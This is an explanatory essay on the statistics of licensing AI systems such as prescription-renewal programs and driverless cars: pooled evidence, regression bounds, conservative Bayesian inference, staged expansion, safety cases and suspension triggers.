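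It is hard to decide which aircraft are similar enough to count as one type. Regulators treated the Boeing 737 MAX as a variant of earlier 737s, so pilots could switch to it after a short course on the differences, with no time in a simulator. The course didn't mention new software that could push the nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a faulty sensor set off that software, and 346 people died. The pilots' experience on older 737s didn't cover the new software, and the FAA later required simulator training.

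Recency rules exist because people lose skills they don't practice. A model with fixed weights keeps its skills and would land a plane the same way after ten years in storage. But its knowledge can go out of date when a new drug reaches the market or doctors change their guidelines. Retesting a medical model after events like these would make more sense than retesting it every 90 days.

### Many copies of one system

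A regulator can pool evidence from copies of the same program. If 1,000 copies each handle one renewal correctly, and the patients are varied, the evidence about the average error rate is as good as if one copy had handled all 1,000. If 1,000 newly qualified doctors each handled one renewal correctly, the regulator would learn almost nothing about any one of them.

The drawback is that copies share their blind spots, so their errors tend to occur together. Suppose a million renewals a year include 100 patients with a rare and dangerous combination of drugs. If 5% of doctors don't know about the danger, about five of those patients will get an unsafe renewal each year. Suppose instead that one program handles all the renewals, with a 5% chance of having the same gap in its knowledge. The expected number of unsafe renewals is still five, but there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of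 100.

However, shared faults are easier to fix. Someone may notice a pattern in a hundred similar errors from one program, and a single correction then protects every later patient. The doctors' five errors happen in different clinics and could continue for decades.

Pooled hours also hide faults that develop slowly. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an incoming missile because its clock had drifted. The drift was harmless over the few hours of continuous use its designers had planned for, but the battery had been running for days. A thousand batteries that each ran for eight hours would have accumulated nearly a year of use without revealing the problem. AI systems that keep notes or work on one task for days could have similar faults, which a million short conversations would not expose.

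Developers can reduce the danger by updating a few copies first. If the imaginary fleet put each release on 5% of its cars, a bad release would affect far fewer people. But those cars would drive only 200,000 miles a week, so it would take about 71 weeks to show that their serious crash rate was below that of human drivers.

### The case for carrying evidence over

If every change to a program erased its record, its developer would have a reason to leave known faults unfixed. Most changes are also small. Correcting a misspelled drug name barely changes a prescription-renewal program, and a regulator who ignored the program's previous 100,000 renewals would be discarding good evidence.

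Regression tests, which repeat old cases to check that a change has not broken anything, can put a number on this. If the new version fails on some case, then either the old version would have failed on it too, or the two versions give different answers. The new failure rate can therefore be no higher than

old failure rate + share of cases on which the versions differ

Suppose the old version handled 1,000 renewals without a serious error, so its serious-error rate is probably below 0.3%. The company runs both versions on 10,000 stored requests from the same kinds of patients, and they give the same answer every time. The versions then probably differ on less than 0.03% of cases, which puts the new version's serious-error rate below 0.33%. (The first two bounds each have 95% confidence, so the third has at least 90%.) If the versions instead differ on 40 requests, doctors need to examine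 only those 40. At five minutes each, that takes less than four hours, while grading all 10,000 would take more than 800.

This method works well for a program that makes a single decision from a fixed set of facts. It works less well for a chatbot, because a new version may ask the patient questions whose answers were never recorded. Recorded drives have the same problem, because they don't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new software. The stored cases must also include the situations that matter. Replaying a million miles of ordinary driving would not have shown how Waymo's new software behaved behind a school bus.

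In conventional software, engineers can sometimes show that a change to one part cannot affect another, so they don't have to retest the second part. Retraining a neural network usually alters weights throughout the model, so there may be no part they can safely leave untested.

A developer's history of safe releases is also evidence, but about the developer. Each release counts as one case, so there is much less of this evidence than the mileage suggests. After 20 consecutive releases without a serious fault, which would take more than two years at one every six weeks, the chance of a serious fault in the next release could still be as high as 14%. The history is more informative if it includes how the developer found its mistakes and how long the fixes took.

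Aviation regulators give limited credit for a good history. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, a company that wants to reuse its established development methods must already have used them for certified software at least as critical as the new product. The FAA may also ask for evidence that the company has resolved earlier problems with those methods. The new software itself must still meet the standard.

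Evidence carries over best when the company can compare the old and new versions directly on representative cases, the users and the work stay the same, and a mistake would be easy to reverse. Correcting a drug name in a renewal program meets all these conditions. If a company replaces the underlying model and starts serving children in the same month, almost none of them hold, and the regulator should treat the program as a new candidate.

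## Combining test results with an operating record

Two regulators can watch a program complete the same 250 renewals without an error and reasonably reach different conclusions if only one of them examined it beforehand. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, accounts for this prior knowledge, which the zero-failure bound leaves out.

### What a clean run adds to an examination

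Suppose a prescribing program has passed a demanding examination. The regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that it makes a serious error in 1 case in 10,000, and a 10% chance that the examination missed a weakness and the true rate is 1 in 100. The program then handles 250 cases without a serious error.

Of 1,000 programs in this position, 900 would be good and 100 bad. About 878 of the good programs (97.5%) and 8 of the bad ones (8%) would complete 250 clean cases. Only 8 of the 886 programs with clean records would then be bad, so a clean record lowers the regulator's estimate of the chance that a program is bad from 10% to about 0.9%.

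Much of the regulator's confidence came from the examination. If the regulator had thought a good program and a bad one equally likely after the examination, the same 250 cases would have left a 7.7% chance that the program was bad.

A clean run helps far less when the bad program is only moderately bad.

| Error rate of the bad program | Errors expected in 250 cases | Chance of a clean run | Doubt left, starting from 10% |
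|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 | 78% | 8% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 9.8% |

A program that errs once in 1,000 cases and one that errs once in 10,000 will both usually get through 250 cases without an error, so 250 clean cases are poor evidence of which one the regulator has. Reducing the probability that it is the more error-prone one to 0.9% would take about 2,800 clean cases.

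Errors can be much more informative. In the original example, a single serious error in the 250 cases would raise the chance that the program is bad from 10% to 48%, because a bad program is about eight times as likely as a good program to make exactly one such error.

The regulator also needs a basis for the 10% starting figure. It could look at earlier systems that passed similar checks and count how many later turned out to have the fault. Medical regulators have almost no such history for generative AI, so for now any starting figure is largely a guess. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI.

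### Assuming as little as possible

The example allowed only two error rates, but a real program could have any rate. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible rate, and hardly anyone has grounds for assigning them in such detail, so analysts often choose a mathematically convenient curve. When the record contains few or no failures, that choice can largely determine the answer.

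Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others, requires the assessor to state only what she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the error rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000". Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that, after a clean record, this curve puts all of the assessor's remaining doubt just above the error rate she is trying to rule out. This is still a cautious assumption, because a far worse program would probably have made an error by now, and one that barely misses the standard is the hardest to catch.

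If the assessor has confidence *θ* that the rate is at most *ε*, then after *n* clean cases her confidence that it is below a limit *p* is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The table applies this to a regulator who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
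| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The zero-failure bound would require about 3,000 cases, though its 95% has a different meaning. A trustworthy examination can therefore remove most of the waiting. But as the last row shows, a regulator who overrates the examination can conclude that she needs no operating record.

For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles without a death could replace RAND's 275 million. But the lower figure requires 90% confidence, before any driving on public roads, that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. The reduction in serious crashes that Waymo reports is far less than hundredfold, so few developers could justify that confidence in advance. With only 10% confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

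Under this method, a fleet with one death would also need 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with about 1 billion using two common starting curves. This is because the least favourable assumption after a death is that a good car would be almost perfect, so the death probably came from a bad one. A clean record, however long, can't support a claim stronger than the *ε* the assessor started with.

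A record from an earlier version or another city counts only partly. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million death-free miles in one city. If the assessor is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous for them, the cars need about 19 million more miles there, but at 80% confidence they need 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that extra experience in the old setting eventually stops helping. In its example, 1,000 clean scenarios in the old setting raise confidence about the new one from 84% to 90%, where it levels off.

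### Extending operation in steps

A regulator can allow a system into use before establishing its lifetime failure rate. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification this way. Airbus A320s had already made over 62 million flights, but flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. That is too few to support a prediction about the aircraft type's whole life, but enough to support one about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six safe months then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

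Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this practice into a calculation of how much more a system can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. They call this amount of operation the confidence horizon, and it grows as the system operates safely.

Suppose tests give 90% confidence that a prescribing program has no fault that could kill a patient, and nobody can say anything about the other 10%. The program then completes 250 cases safely. The same conservative reasoning gives these limits on the risk of going further:

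| Further cases allowed | Highest chance of at least one fatal error |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4% |
| 250 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.5% |
| 2,500 | 7.3% |
| No limit | 10% |

Doubling the experience from 250 cases to 500 is fairly safe because a fault likely to appear in the second 250 would probably have appeared in the first. Larger steps leave more room for faults too rare to have appeared yet. Utah's stages for Doctronic go from 250 to 1,000 and then to no limit, and this reasoning gives the least support to removing the limit.

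The limit should be a number of cases rather than a period of time. A company that handles 100 cases a week reaches 1,000 in ten weeks, but it would get there in one week if it signed up ten times as many clinics. Bishop and colleagues show how a developer could control its fleet's growth to keep the risk within the agreed limit.

If the program has a fatal fault, somebody may die from it even if officials allow its use to expand only in steps. But the death is more likely to happen while few people are using the program, and officials can then stop the expansion.

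### Which evidence suits which failure

Operating records work best for errors that are frequent and can be corrected. If a program chooses the wrong pack size in 2% of renewals, 1,000 ordinary cases will contain about 20 such errors. That is enough to estimate the rate to within about one percentage point, and pharmacists can correct the mistakes. Staged tests would estimate the rate poorly, because it depends on which patients turn up.

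Rare but serious errors need the opposite approach. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 involves a dangerous combination of drugs. A run of 250 ordinary cases has only a 2.5% chance of including one, so a clean run is almost no evidence of how the program handles the combination. An examiner can instead write 300 varied cases that all contain it. If the program gets every one right, it probably fails on fewer than 1% of such cases. Since these are one renewal in 10,000, this kind of error should affect fewer than one renewal in a million. Showing this with ordinary cases would take 3 million.

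Pharmacy records can show how often a dangerous drug combination occurs, and staged cases can show how often the program handles it wrongly. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of how often the program will make that error in actual use. The estimate covers only dangers that the examiner thought of, and it is reliable only if the staged cases are as hard as real ones.

Tests or shadow deployment should reveal errors that are both serious and frequent before the software can harm anyone. Regulators can usually leave rare, minor errors for the developer to fix as users report them.

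For the gravest failures, the chance that the whole analysis is wrong often matters most. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave the example of an engineer who is 90% sure that a system has an accident on one mission in 10 million. If she is wrong, the rate could be one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. Improving the claimed rate to one in a billion would make no noticeable difference.

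A backup claim would help much more. If the engineer can show that the rate is no worse than one in 10,000 even when her main argument fails, the overall risk drops to about one in 100,000. In a prescribing program, the backup could be a short piece of conventional software that blocks every renewal involving a combination on a forbidden list, whatever the language model recommends. Engineers can check this software far more thoroughly than they can check the model, but it protects only against the dangers on its list.

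### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case connects this evidence to the licensing decision. It starts with a precise claim about the system in its intended use and breaks that claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence and assumptions. The table shows part of a safety case for an imaginary prescribing program.

| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
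| Fewer than 1 renewal in 200 contains a serious error | One error in 1,000 graded real cases | Errors in the monthly sample exceed a set number |
| The program catches at least 99% of listed drug combinations | No failures in 300 staged cases | It misses one in real use |
| Reviewers notice most errors | They found 80% of planted errors | They find fewer than 60% |
| Clinics use the version that the examiners tested | Software logs | The supplier changes the model |

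Setting the argument out this way exposes gaps that a list of test scores would hide. Here, the first claim depends on the third. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, one recorded error in 1,000 cases gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the error rate, so the evidence doesn't quite support "fewer than 1 in 200" (0.5%).

Industries differ in how much statistical evidence they expect. Bishop and colleagues contrast Western civil aviation with the British nuclear industry. Aviation regulators accept proof that a company followed good practices in developing its software, while Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for an argument with two "legs", one about how well the developer built the system and one from independent checks that include statistical testing. The British approach seems better suited to AI, because good development practices reveal less about a model that learned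 its behaviour from data. But the legs must be independent of each other. If each leg has a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1% if their flaws are unrelated, but up to 10% if they share a flaw, such as relying on the same unrepresentative set of patients.

A safety case can be persuasive but wrong. The developer usually writes it and chooses what to include. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly an assessment made before operation can fail. UL 4600, the American standard for driverless vehicles, therefore treats the safety case as a document that the developer keeps revising as operating experience accumulates.

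Some of that experience consists of warning signs rather than accidents, such as near misses or a human driver taking over. These are common enough to reveal a problem early. But Zhao and colleagues warn against using a falling number of takeovers as proof of safety, because drivers may have come to trust the car and stopped intervening.

### When to suspend an authorization

Regulators should choose the triggers for suspension before the software goes into use, while nobody depends on it yet. A single event should be enough to trigger suspension if the safety case relied on that event being extremely unlikely. For more common errors, the trigger has to allow for random variation in how often they occur.

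Suppose doctors review 200 renewals a month and the regulator accepts an error rate of 2%, or about four errors a month. If the regulator acts at nine or more errors, a program that meets the standard will set off a false alarm in about 2% of months, which means at least one false alarm in about one year in five. If the true rate doubles to 4%, the trigger has a 40% chance of catching the increase in the first month and nearly an 80% chance within three. A lower trigger would catch the increase sooner but interrupt good programs more often.

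The monitoring methods that the FDA is considering fit this pattern. According to WSGR, the manufacturer might repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians grade samples of real cases, and watch for changes in performance, comparing the results each time with limits set in advance. A November 2025 workshop held by PHTI, an American institute that evaluates health technology, proposed safety limits that tighten if harmful events increase.

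A failure of the monitoring should also be a trigger. If the company stops sending data, or its reviewers stop finding planted errors, the absence of reported harm is no longer evidence of safety.

The regulator can suspend the software without switching it off, by returning it to the previous stage, in which doctors approve each case beforehand, as a hospital does with a resident who has started to make mistakes. Patients keep their service, so officials have less reason to hesitate before ordering a suspension.

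### Who bears the risk while the record grows

The first patients, and the people who share the road with the first cars, have to bear the risk of a new system. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) argues for accepting that risk early. Nidhi Kalra, who also co-wrote RAND's study of test mileage, and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If sales start in 2040 instead, when the cars are nearly perfect, they save 580,000. RAND found no conditions, among those it explored, in which waiting for large safety gains led to fewer deaths in the long run.

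Most of the benefit comes from starting 20 years sooner. The model also assumes that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, which is plausible but depends on the developer finding and fixing what goes wrong.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody could tell whether the cars were 10% safer. By the method in RAND's earlier study, demonstrating this from death rates would take about 50 billion miles of driving, or roughly 250 years at Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026. Kalra acknowledges the problem, asking how anyone could know how safe a car is before it is widely used. A "10% safer" rule would therefore sometimes admit cars that were more dangerous than human drivers. Its supporters can reply that the first fleets would be small, so a mistake would kill few people if regulators noticed it in time.

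Kalra thinks the right standard for release lies somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She doesn't recommend release at the first sign of an advantage, because a crash could provoke a backlash that halts the industry. When RAND published the work, her husband was president of Nuro, a robotics company he had co-founded. RAND says that neither he nor the company influenced the work.

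In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether a similar trade could be acceptable for medical AI, with more uncertainty before marketing in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The agency already has a pilot, TEMPO, that exempts companies from the usual requirement for authorization before marketing while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to offer cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone, MedTech Dive reports.

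The case for the trade is that waiting also harms patients. Only about one in four American adults with high blood pressure has it under control, according to PHTI. People at PHTI's workshop wanted regulators to compare AI with the care patients actually receive, and some patients receive none. They disagreed about whether to begin with low-risk patients, who are safer to learn on, or with the sickest, who have the most to gain.

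The FDA has offered such a trade before. Lenz points to older guidance under which data gathered after release could settle remaining questions about whether a device works, but says the agency has been reluctant to use that guidance. She adds that some of the new monitoring ideas may need powers the FDA lacks. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA is also asking how to divide the monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well.

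The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. When the FDA asked about tracking the performance of AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting and industry groups opposed universal monitoring requirements, MedTech Dive reported. If companies won both arguments, patients would have less evidence about a device before its release and little additional evidence afterwards.

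Monitoring can replace earlier evidence only for harm that it would detect. Suppose a device handles 100,000 cases a year and seriously harms the patient in one of every 10,000. Ten patients are harmed each year, and if each injury has a one in ten chance of being reported to the manufacturer, there is a 35% chance that the manufacturer hears of none. Some harm is especially hard to recognise. For example, a patient who has a stroke after two years on an unsuitable drug looks like any other stroke patient.

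Consent is another difficulty. A patient can agree to use software whose safety is still uncertain if someone explains the uncertainty and she has a real alternative, but she may not have one in a county with no available doctor. Pedestrians and other drivers never get to choose whether to share the road with driverless cars. Human drivers also impose risks on people who haven't agreed to them, so lack of consent alone can't rule out driverless cars. But it strengthens the case for keeping early risks small and compensating people who are injured.

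The last objection is that provisional permission tends to become permanent. By the time bad results arrive, patients rely on the product, clinics have reorganised around it and its maker has money to fight for it. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on limited evidence and required a further trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug kept its approval until 2023.

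An authorization that expires would shift the burden of proof to the developer. The regulator could permit only the next 1,000 renewals unless the developer shows that the record so far meets the standard set at the start. If that evidence were late or unclear, the authorization would lapse without anyone having to prove that the software had hurt somebody.
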